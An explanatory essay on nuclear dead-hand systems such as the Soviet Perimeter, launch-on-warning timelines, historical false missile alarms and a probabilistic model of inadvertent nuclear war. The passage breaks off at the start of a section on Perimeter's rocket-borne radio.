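# Nuclear dead-hand systems and the risk of launch on a false signal such as a meteoroid strike

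## Nuclear retaliation and the thirty-minute flight of a missile

A dead hand is a system that orders or enables nuclear retaliation when an attack has killed a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. The known example is Perimeter, a Soviet and now Russian system that has reportedly been in service since 1985. It monitors for nuclear explosions on home territory and for a loss of communication with the high command.

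A dead-hand system might respond to a false signal. A meteoroid entering the atmosphere can explode with the energy of a nuclear weapon, and analysts of accidental war have asked whether such an explosion could trigger a dead hand. No meteoroid has ever done so, and much else would have to go wrong before any missile was launched. Identifying those other failures requires understanding how nuclear states plan to retaliate and how little time a missile attack leaves them.

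### Striking back after an attack

Nuclear deterrence depends on second strike, the ability to take a nuclear attack and still hit back. In a bad enough crisis, a state might attack if it could destroy all of its enemy's weapons at once, but it presumably won't if it expects a devastating reply. This is why the United States and Russia spread their weapons across underground silos, bombers and submarines. The submarines matter most for second strike because they are hard for an attacker to find.

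But surviving weapons are useless without an order to fire them. In the United States, only the president can lawfully order the release of any of the nearly four thousand weapons in the stockpile (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). So instead of hunting for every submarine, an attacker could win with a decapitation strike, which targets the handful of people who could order a reply and the command posts and radio links that would carry the order.

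Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network that links sensors, leaders and weapons. It must satisfy the "always/never" rule described in *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), which requires that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work when he hasn't. These two requirements conflict, because anything that makes a launch more certain after the leaders are dead also adds a way for one to happen while they are alive and haven't ordered it.

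A government that believes missiles are on their way can launch on warning, which means firing after sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead has landed. It can also ride out the attack, which means absorbing it first and deciding afterwards how to respond. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that riding out an attack gives the president and his advisers more time to understand events and lowers the chance of retaliating against a false alarm. But the country must then accept whatever damage the warheads do, which may include the president's death.

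(The vocabulary here is a mess. Many American sources use "launch under attack" for what is here launch on warning, while Hays keeps the phrase for a reply that comes after the first detonations. He adds that American plans contain elements of all these postures, and that Washington deliberately leaves its adversaries unsure which one it would follow.)

One old answer to decapitation is predelegation, in which the leader authorises subordinates in advance to launch under stated conditions. President Eisenhower took it up in the 1950s because the United States had almost no early warning and no quick way to send orders from the White House to the forces. His first authorisation, in April 1956, covered only air defence units facing enemy bombers. By 1959 certain commanders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons in reply to a major attack if they had no time or no means to reach the president.

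Officials soon came to dislike the predelegation they had set up. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a subordinate commander who faced a large Russian military action and couldn't reach Washington could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Knight-Boyle also describes standing orders, codenamed "Furtherance", that ran from 1957 to 1968. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, they called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked. In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended a major revision, and Johnson agreed. Later governments kept cutting back predelegation, and the last formal one, to the commander of North American air defence, seems to have ended in 1992.

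Furtherance was close to a dead hand, with officers in place of sensors. It was also fail-deadly, the opposite of fail-safe. A railway signal that drops to "stop" when its power fails is fail-safe because the fault leads to a harmless outcome. In a fail-deadly system, losing contact with the leadership pushes the system towards launch, so that an attacker gains nothing by killing the leaders. In Britain's version, each prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the captains of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if all communications are lost. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

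### Where the half hour goes

A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States. One from a submarine close to the American coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). A government that wants to fire before the warheads land has only the flight time to spot the launch, judge whether it is real, find the leader, decide, send the order and get its own missiles out of the ground.

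The clearest public account of those minutes is Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), which sets out the steps in the American response to a Russian attack. Blair was once a launch officer for Minuteman, the American silo-based missile, and the National Security Archive (2019) considers him the most persistent and well-informed critic of launch on warning. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian organisation for aerospace warning, and STRATCOM, which runs the American nuclear forces, carry out most of the early steps.

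| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Russian missiles leave the ground |
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the heat of their engines and sends the data to the warning centres |
| 4 | Teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial in any advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends a response |
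| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president gives the order and proves his identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon's command centre transmits the order |
| 20 to 22 | Launch crews check the order, set targets and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | American silo-based missiles fire |
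| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

The president has seven minutes to decide whether to launch, less than a quarter of the missile's flight. Radar data, the independent check on the satellites, arrives between minute 10 and minute 15. If it arrives late in that window, the president has only two minutes to consider both kinds of evidence. The last American missile leaves its silo at minute 27, and the first Russian warhead may arrive in that same minute, so taking longer to decide risks losing missiles still in the ground.

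Other estimates differ, partly because they count from different starting points. Another edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives the president less than ten minutes. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* allows two or three at best, after the military has used its share of the half hour to check for a false alarm. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope". Much of the real procedure is secret, so outsiders can't say which figure is right. Critics of launch on warning have reason to make the window look small, though Blair's seven minutes is longer than Lewis's three. None of these estimates would give advisers time for a proper debate.

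A missile launched from a submarine close to shore leaves much less time to decide. In Blair's schedule, ten minutes pass before the president has heard a full briefing, and five more pass between his order and the first launch. Those fifteen minutes include no time for deliberation and equal about the whole flight time of the submarine's missile. Staff would surely skip steps, and Knight-Boyle reports that in a massive surprise attack the officers in charge would probably bring the president in immediately, without working up through the ranks. Even so, the government may have to choose between deciding almost by reflex and not deciding before the first warheads land.

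The deadline matters most for missiles in silos, whose positions are known, and for leaders, who may not live to give an order later. In the same schedule, American submarines start firing between minutes 35 and 40, after Russian warheads have begun to land. They can wait because the attacker doesn't know where they are. Knight-Boyle notes that the president can also wait to see where the missiles strike before he chooses a response, though she quotes former defence secretary William Perry and his co-author Tom Collina, who argue that American policy pushes the president towards launching.

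Crews can turn a bomber around in the air, but nobody can recall or disarm a ballistic missile after launch. Missiles have no remote "destruct" command because an enemy could steal it. If the warning proves false at minute 25, missiles launched at minute 22 will still arrive.

### Missiles in flight and explosions on the ground

That schedule covers only missile warning, the system of satellites, radars and command centres that detects missiles in flight. A dead hand has a different function, though popular accounts often confuse the two.

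Missile warning systems look for an attack before any bomb has gone off, using evidence such as a rocket's heat or a track on a radar screen. The leaders are still alive, and the aim is to tell them quickly enough for a person to decide within minutes. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, a guide to a preserved Minuteman site, names only two sources for an American warning: infrared satellites, and coastal radars that watch for missiles from submarines. Neither helps if the attack has already landed and there is no president to call.

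A dead hand relies on evidence that nuclear weapons have already exploded on home soil and that the leadership has stopped communicating. The National Interest's *Dead Hand* quotes a much-repeated account of how Perimeter, the Soviet system, works. In that account, somebody must first switch the system on. It then checks for signs that a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet territory. If it finds them, it checks for a working link to the war room of the General Staff, the top of the Soviet military command. If the link works and no further sign of attack comes for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts itself down on the assumption that officials are still alive to give an order. If the link is dead, the system moves towards launch.

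A dead hand is meant to respond after missiles have landed, so waiting another quarter of an hour makes comparatively little difference. This is a real advantage over launch on warning, where the lack of time causes most of the harm. But the people best placed to recognise a mistake are, by assumption, dead or out of reach.

Missile warning systems and dead hands are also prone to different errors. Missile warning can raise a false alarm when something resembles a rocket in flight, such as a trick of the light on a satellite's sensor or a computer fault. A dead hand could do so only if it was switched on, something resembled a nuclear explosion on or above the ground, and communications with the leadership failed at about the same time. A meteoroid has no engine and gives off no rocket plume, but it can produce a very large explosion, which is why it comes up in connection with Perimeter.

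### The Soviet fear of decapitation

Soviet planners faced the same thirty-minute missile flight time as the Americans, but submarines were a worse problem for them. American missile submarines could patrol within a short flight of Soviet territory, and their missiles became more accurate over the 1970s and 1980s. Accuracy matters especially for decapitation, because a missile that lands a kilometre or two off target will still wreck a city but may not destroy a deep command bunker. Work on what became Perimeter began in about 1974.

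In a 1972 command exercise, Soviet leaders heard a briefing in which an American strike killed 80 million citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of the country's industrial capacity. The briefers then asked Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, to push a button. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?" The story appears in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). It is one man's memory from about two decades later, but it's hard to see why he would invent such an unflattering story.

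A former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that ran the Soviet land-based missiles, gave a similar account in a December 1992 interview. The National Security Archive holds notes of the interview. He said that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first, and that NATO's refusal to rule out a first strike confirmed his belief. He was in charge of the missile force's control systems, and because a first strike was the main fear, the main design aim was a system that could launch promptly.

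A document from the time is better evidence than memories, which can shift to suit the teller. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* reports on a secret speech by Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, found in the Ukrainian KGB archives. Andropov said that from 1981 the service's main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", above all preparations for a nuclear strike. The speech shows that the Soviet fear of a nuclear strike was sincere and reached the highest level, though it does not show that Washington was planning one. That fear is enough to explain what the Soviet Union built.

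Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, places the invention of the dead-hand scheme in the 1970s, when its purpose was to stop a sudden strike from paralysing the Soviet arsenal. Some accounts give a central role to the Pershing II, an American missile that arrived in West Germany in 1983 and could reach Soviet territory in minutes. The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, an opinion piece, says the Soviets began to consider their options around then. The Pershings can't have started the project, though they may well have added urgency when it was nearly finished.

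The answers to decapitation that didn't involve automation each had a weakness. The rocket forces first tried launching faster, but that still required a leader who could take in a warning and decide within a few minutes. By 1984 that leader was Konstantin Chernenko, whom Mikhail Gorbachev remembered as bent, with trembling hands, dropping his papers as he spoke. Riding out the attack would fail if the attack killed everyone with the authority to reply. Predelegation would have given generals a standing power to start a nuclear war, the same danger that had worried Bundy about the American orders. A dead hand appeared to let the leaders hold their fire on a doubtful warning without giving any officer launch authority in ordinary times, and to leave the Americans nothing to gain by destroying Moscow first.

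Blair described a system that would launch thousands of warheads automatically once the top commanders were dead or out of action. If it worked, an attacker would gain nothing by killing them. Later accounts differ on how automatic the system was.

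## How missile warning works and how it has given false alarms

Soviet leaders had good reason to want an alternative to launch on warning, because a warning can be wrong. Catching a mistake in time depends on the sensors that detect a rocket's flame, and on the computers and officers that process the warning before it reaches the leader who must decide whether to launch.

### From a rocket's heat to the president

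Much of what the public knows about the American warning chain comes from a Senate investigation. The resulting report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes the same order of detection as Blair's schedule, in which infrared satellites detect an attack first and ground radars detect it some minutes later.

Dual phenomenology is the rule that both infrared sensors and radars must report an attack. It is useful because the two kinds of sensor give false alarms for different reasons. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like a rocket's flame to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo. A dead rocket stage falling out of orbit produces a clear radar echo, but it has no burning motor for an infrared sensor to detect.

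A satellite's data needs interpretation even when the satellite works perfectly. The system compares each flare of heat with signatures recorded from earlier Soviet launches, and many other things in the atmosphere and on the ground look similar. Engineers can make the system less sensitive to reduce the number of irrelevant reports officers receive, but it may then miss a launch. Hart and Goldwater call this balance "a continuing problem".

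Officers sort the doubtful reports in a series of conference calls. In 1980 the calls linked four command posts: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (which then ran the bombers and the silo-based missiles), the Pentagon's command centre and its standby in Maryland. The first call was a missile display conference, in which duty officers looked at the data and the NORAD commander judged whether it showed a threat to North America. If he thought it might, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Those on the call could also order early steps to protect the forces, such as getting aircraft ready to take off. The president joined only if the process reached a third stage, the missile attack conference.

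Hart and Goldwater's counts for the eighteen months from January 1979 to June 1980 show how many reports dropped out at each level.

| Type of conference | Number |
|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display, to evaluate a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 |

The routine conferences happened because sensors had detected harmless physical events or because operators had moved or reset a sensor. Nobody had convened a missile attack conference by the time the senators reported.

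Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, built to detect submarine-launched missiles, tracked an old rocket body close to falling out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and an impact. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the early path of one indicated that it could have been headed for the United States. Faults on the ground caused the other two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980, when no sensor had detected anything.

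(GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, counts five conferences rather than four. It adds one for a repeat of the computer fault on 6 June 1980. The senators are probably right to leave it out, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that same day, records that staff contained the alarm below that level.)

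Anthony Barrett points out in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a 2016 RAND analysis, that dual phenomenology screens out errors that affect only the satellites or only the radars, but not faults in the computers that carry the data to the command posts. It also doesn't help when something looks like an attack to both kinds of sensor. Barrett's example is an American long-range missile with a conventional warhead, fired at a third country on a path that crosses or passes near Russia. Russian satellites and radars would both report it correctly, but Russian leaders would still have to guess what it carried.

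A state that launches on warning can act on a warning from one kind of sensor or wait for the other kind to confirm it. Waiting rules out more false alarms but leaves the leader fewer minutes to decide.

### The warning systems of 2026

The American system still has the same two layers, satellites and ground radars. The Space-Based Infrared System has replaced the satellites of the 1970s and 1980s, and the last of its six high-orbit satellites was launched in August 2022. Modernised versions of the old radars still cover the northern approaches and the coasts.

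Russia's satellites are in worse condition, though outsiders disagree about how much worse. Its current type, the Tundra, follows an elongated orbit that keeps it high over the northern hemisphere most of the time. Russia has launched six, of which four may have been operational in January 2026, according to *Early warning*, a reference page of the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces project. Four should be able to watch every likely launch area continuously, but reliable detection would probably require all ten planned satellites.

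The available evidence suggests that between one and four Tundra satellites still work. In March 2025 three appeared to be working. By December, orbital data suggested that only Cosmos-2552 still was, because the others had stopped making the regular orbit corrections that earlier Russian warning satellites needed. Other satellite watchers objected that the four newest satellites had roughly kept their stations, and that all four began to drift west together around September 2025, which looks more like a planned move than four breakdowns at once. One observer also picked up radio activity consistent with normal operation. The analyst who made the December estimate then conceded that he might have written the satellites off too early, but he kept some of his doubts. The project's *Blog archive* lists no later post on the state of the satellites, and the last launch it lists was in November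 2022.

Russia's radars are more numerous. *Early warning* lists working stations from Kaliningrad on the Baltic to Yeniseysk in Siberia. It includes the two radars at Armavir, in southern Russia, although Ukrainian drones attacked that site in May 2024 and appear to have damaged both. Outsiders don't know whether they are working again. In a history of the Russian warning system written while it was decaying, Podvig thought Russia would probably not be able to rebuild it. The new radars show that he was too pessimistic about the ground-based half of the system, but it is less clear that he was wrong about the satellites.

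Russia has never relied on satellites as heavily as the United States does, so losing a few is not an emergency, but it does weaken the cross-check. Barrett describes a hypothetical case. A north-facing Russian radar begins to fail its tests, and budget troubles delay both its repair and the replacement of a lost satellite. The one satellite with a view of the northern United States then detects flares near the American missile fields. They might be launches, a fire at a gas plant, or sunlight on high cloud. Before the satellite can look again, a piece of orbital debris destroys it. The operators now have one ambiguous report and a suspicious loss of contact, and they must still report to their leaders. Each failure is ordinary on its own, and it takes a coincidence to bring them together, but that coincidence is less unlikely when the system has few working sensors.

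China is building up the same two layers. In 2019 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was helping it to create a missile warning system. The US Defense Department's annual reports on the Chinese military describe infrared satellites, large ground radars and a move towards launch on warning, which the department calls "early warning counterstrike". These reports are an adversary's reading of a secretive programme. If they are right, a third large nuclear power will have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is false. There is no public record of how China handles false alarms that compares with the American one.

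### A training tape, a chip and a research rocket

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The warning went out across the American command network. Minuteman missile crews received preliminary launch warnings, and bomber crews went to their aircraft. According to press reports at the time, the false alarm lasted about six minutes.

Officers cancelled the false alert because neither the radars nor the satellites showed an attack. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the radars could detect missiles launched close to the coast and warheads that had risen above the horizon, while the satellites could detect launches almost anywhere on Earth. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time and that some officers doubted the warning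 from the beginning.

Accounts of the cause vary a little. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames a technician who mistakenly put a training tape simulating a large Soviet attack into a NORAD computer. GAO says somebody accidentally fed test data into the live warning system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* refers to routine testing of an overworked computer system. All three probably describe the same mistake. Testing seems to have been the root cause, since NORAD responded by building a separate site in Colorado Springs where programmers could try out software without touching the live system.

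In the best-known story about that day, a phone call at three in the morning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with news of a Soviet attack, and he learned it was a false alarm just before he was going to call the president. The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November, but the time would also fit the next alarm, which began at 2:26 a.m., so the story may combine the two.

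UPI (2019) reports that Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter of the "tremendous danger" of such an error. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that he found the complacency about them disturbing.

The next alarm came on 3 June 1980. A display at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft anyway and had them start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed missiles coming from Soviet territory. A little later, the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines as well.

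Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks.

Sensors designed to detect missiles launched from submarines sent their data directly to all four command posts, and NORAD also sent its own analysis to each post. An officer at the Strategic Air Command could therefore compare the sensor data with NORAD's analysis. This check was weaker for an apparent attack by land-based missiles, because most of the sensors designed to detect them reported only to NORAD.

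The cause was a faulty chip in a device that packaged NORAD's messages for the other command posts. To show that the lines were open, NORAD sent a constant stream of filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. When engineers ran the system in the same configuration three days later to find the fault, the system produced another false warning, and bomber crews again started their engines.

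The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference largely to end the false alarm and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling the conference also triggered a standard precaution, and the Pacific's airborne command post prepared to take off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no missiles were coming.

Afterwards NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack, and installed a display that let its staff see for the first time what it was sending out. The Strategic Air Command, which had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, now required him under most conditions to compare NORAD's warning with the direct data first. In 1985 GAO told Congress that the chip had cost 46 cents and that fixing it, along with the test procedures and facilities, had cost over $16 million.

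Hart and Goldwater insist that the country was in no way close to nuclear war, because people judged the data correctly at each step. GAO's witness thought that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views can be right, because starting a bomber's engines is a long way from launching a missile, but the Soviet Union might have observed it and reacted. The senators also raised a problem that gets less attention, which is that the staff seemed confused even after deciding that the data was false. They might not have recognised a real attack if one had followed. Staff who learn to dismiss false alarms quickly may also dismiss a real one.

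On 25 January 1995, a team in northern Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights, and it set off a false alarm in Russia. Barrett notes that on Russian radar the rocket apparently looked like a missile launched from a submarine. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks before, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin and activated his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal that connects a Russian president with his commanders. Radar operators kept tracking the rocket and saw that it was heading away from Russia. It came down near the Arctic island of Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

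Barrett offers a reason why a single rocket got such high-level attention, even though one rocket would be a strange way to begin a nuclear war. Russian officers apparently feared an electromagnetic pulse attack, in which one warhead explodes high above a country and its burst of radio energy damages electronics far below. An attacker might use such a blast to blind Russia before the main strike.

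It is unclear, though, how seriously Russian leaders took the alarm. Much of the dramatic account relies on the word of Yeltsin, who told journalists the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. He suggested that somebody might have been testing Russia because the media kept calling its army weak. The army was doing badly in Chechnya that month, so he had good reason to want to appear in command. Activating the briefcase also opens a consultation, which doesn't mean that anyone has recommended a launch. But nobody has shown that he invented the episode, and a warning that reaches the president is serious whatever he thinks of it. The rocket certainly set off a high-level alert, but it is not known whether anyone in the consultation believed that Russia was under attack.

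In September 1983, sunlight caused Soviet satellites to falsely report American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the reports to be wrong.

### Why the same alarm is more convincing in a crisis

The relative calm of November 1979 helped the officers who doubted the attack on their screens. They were right to let it influence them. How far to believe an alarm depends on how good the sensor is, but also on how likely an attack was before the alarm came. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

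P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the chance that an attack is under way given that the alarm has sounded.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. Suppose also that, in a quiet period, the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. Over ten million such days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so an alarm would mean about a 1 per cent chance of attack.

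Now suppose there is a severe crisis, and the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100. Over 10,000 such days there would again be 100 attacks and 99 correct alarms, but only about ten false alarms, because there would be far fewer peaceful days on which one could occur. An alarm from the same sensor would now mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack.

A second sensor can change the chance that a reported attack is real as much as the crisis does. Suppose a radar has the same invented accuracy as the satellite, and its errors are completely independent of the satellite's. If both report an attack in the quiet period, the chance that it is real rises from about 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. If the satellite reports an attack in the crisis and the radar detects nothing, the chance falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent. This is the mathematical case for waiting for the radar,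 but it depends heavily on the two sensors' errors being independent. The 1980 chip failure would have removed that independence for anyone who relied only on NORAD's processed messages.

In practice, nobody knows the true chance of an attack on a given day, so leaders use their own estimate, which may be badly wrong. Suppose the real chance is 1 in 100,000 but frightened leaders believe it is 1 in 100. Reasoning correctly from that estimate, they will take the alarm to mean a 91 per cent chance that they are under attack, when the right figure is 1 per cent. Barrett warns of such one-sided crises. His example is Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that he says Soviet leaders temporarily misread as cover for a nuclear strike. A false alarm during those days would have reached people already inclined to believe it, while the Americans saw no crisis that called for extra care.

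### A model of the yearly risk

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a yearly probability of inadvertent war, by which they mean that the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that the other has attacked and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The figures below come from their June 2013 preprint, which carries a warning that the final published version differs significantly.

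They began with a fault tree, a diagram that shows which failures must occur together and which can cause harm alone. Under low tension, a launch requires a false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, the promotion of that alarm to a missile attack conference, and a decision by the leader to fire. During a crisis, there is also a second route, in which an alarm that would normally stay at the lowest level can move up simply because nobody has explained it before time runs out. Another route is a nuclear attack by terrorists, which one country might mistake for an attack by the other.

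They then treated false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that the alarms arrive at random and independently of one another, at a constant average rate. If the rate is x a year, the chance of at least one in t years is:

P = 1 − e^(−xt)

An OR gate adds rates, while an AND gate multiplies a rate by the chance that each further condition also holds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are two serious false alarms a year, one in twenty reaches the president, and he launches in response to one in twenty of those. The rate of mistaken launches is then 2 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.005 a year, which gives a 22 per cent chance of at least one over fifty years.

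In the model, shorter warning times sharply increase the chance that a leader must decide before an alarm is explained. If operators take y minutes on average to resolve an alarm and the leader has w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−w/y). With an invented average of three minutes, about 4 per cent of alarms would still be unresolved after ten minutes, and about 72 per cent after one minute.

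The model's inputs came from public sources, many of them old. Barrett and colleagues took the number of false alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983. The yearly counts of missile display conferences called over possible threats were 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 and 255, and the model picked among them with equal probability. (The 78 matches Hart and Goldwater's count for 1979.) Three of the seven years had two threat assessment conferences each, and the other four had none. The yearly chance of a crisis between the two countries ranged from zero to 6 per cent, with a most likely value of 2 per cent, equivalent to one Cuban missile crisis in fifty years. They assumed a crisis would last between 13 and 30 days. They then ran the model 10,000 times with different values from these ranges.

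They reported results for two cases. In the "Danger Calm" case, leaders might fire on a false alarm at any time, while in the "Safe Calm" case they would believe a false alarm only in a crisis.

| Yearly chance of a launch on a false alarm | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 per cent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The range matters more than the average here. In the first case, the top of the range is 350 times the bottom. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and overall trends than to particular values.

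The range is wide partly because of how the model treats events that have never happened. No leader has fired on a false alarm, so there is no record of how often one would. The model starts by treating every probability as equally likely, then updates on the number of times the event could have happened and didn't. After n such cases, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2), so ten safe outcomes still leave an estimated one in twelve chance of disaster on the next occasion. This is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it pushes the estimate up when there are few cases. Oddly, it also means that if false alarms become rarer, there are fewer safe outcomes to learn from, so the model gives each remaining alarm a higher probability of escalating.

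Fifty years without a mistaken launch is rough evidence against the highest estimates of the risk, but it hardly distinguishes among the rest. If the chance had been 7 per cent every year, the probability of going fifty years without a mistaken launch would have been about 3 per cent. At 2 per cent a year it would have been about 36 per cent, and at 0.9 per cent about 64 per cent. The risk has surely changed over time, so this record doesn't establish what it is now.

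Other assumptions could make the model's estimate too high or too low. The model treats the Russian system as roughly equivalent to the American one. It also assumes that both countries wait for warnings from two kinds of sensor in calm times, act on one in a crisis, and are prepared to launch before warheads land. Specialists dispute the last assumption for the Soviet side, and a 2019 post in *Blog archive* flatly denies in its title that the Soviet Union had a launch-on-warning posture. If Russia would in practice ride out an attack before retaliating, the model overstates the danger from Russian false alarms. The model could also understate the danger, because it leaves out any failure that nobody thought to include in the tree.

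The model is more useful for comparing remedies, since many of its errors affect the figures before and after in similar ways. Barrett and colleagues tested two. Under one, each country keeps its missile submarines so far from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. Under the other, a country secretly takes its missiles off alert half of the time. Podvig had proposed this second measure, and he argued that an attacker who can't tell when the missiles are off alert must assume that they are always on. These are the median yearly risks:

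| Measure | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert half of the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both lower their alert half of the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Moving the submarines does better in every comparison. If both countries do it, the risk falls by two thirds in one case and by nine tenths in the other. It gives operators longer to explain each false alarm, though it doesn't prevent any. The benefit appears only if the other side believes that the submarines have moved away, which is difficult to prove because submarines are designed to be hard to find. Barrett and colleagues think the countries might be able to exchange information on submarine positions and do some checking of it. Navies would probably object strongly to such an arrangement.

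The weakness of lowering the alert is that a government is likely to put its missiles back on alert in a crisis, just when a false alarm is most convincing. The calculation leaves this out. It assumes that missiles are off alert half of the time and that a false alarm during those periods is harmless. In the Safe Calm case all of the risk comes from crises, so lowering the alert might achieve very little.

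### Notification and shared warning data

States can also reduce false alarms by notifying each other of events that could be mistaken for an attack. The oldest such arrangement still in force is the agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971. Each side promised to notify the other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. Each also promised to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

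Another clause deals with warning systems. The two sides must notify each other immediately if these systems detect "unidentified objects" or show signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. In principle, the treaty obliges the Russian government to ask the other side about a puzzling track on an officer's radar. In practice, someone would have to contact a suspected attacker within minutes and believe its answer. The agreement has no expiry date, and neither government has publicly withdrawn from it.

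Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every test of a long-range missile from land or from a submarine. Each notice includes the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should come down. The notices pass between two permanently staffed offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. In February 2023, Russia suspended its part in New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, but said it would keep sending the notices. In November 2024, it used the same channel to warn Washington about half an hour before it fired a new medium-range missile at Ukraine, although the 1988 agreement didn't cover missiles of that type.

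China takes part in fewer of these arrangements. It has a launch-notification agreement with Russia but had no equivalent with the United States in September 2024, when it voluntarily gave Washington some advance notice of a long-range missile test into the Pacific.

The more ambitious plan was a joint data exchange centre in Moscow, which Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to build in June 2000 but which has never opened. American and Russian officers would have sat together there and watched launch data from both countries' warning systems. A Russian officer with a gap in his satellite coverage could then have checked a doubtful radar track against American infrared data within moments. The project stalled over taxes and over who would be liable for accidents during the work, and then relations between the two governments worsened.

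A shared centre would still have required each side to trust data that the other could have doctored, and that trust might have broken down early in a real crisis. The centre would probably have been most useful for ordinary confusion such as that of 1995, when a correct notice existed but didn't reach the people watching the radar. Advance notice also works only for planned launches, so it can't cover a failing chip or a meteoroid that no telescope has detected.

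## How the Soviet Perimeter system works

If the high command in Moscow receives a missile warning it can't confirm, it can switch on Perimeter and wait. The system's next steps are only partly known.

Neither the Soviet nor the Russian government has published Perimeter's design. Outsiders have pieced it together from what a few former Soviet officials told Western researchers between 1992 and 2009, missile flights that American intelligence tracked, and short remarks by Russian commanders. These sources agree fairly well about the rockets and radios, but not about whether a person has to decide before anything is launched.

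### Why the Soviets put a radio on a rocket

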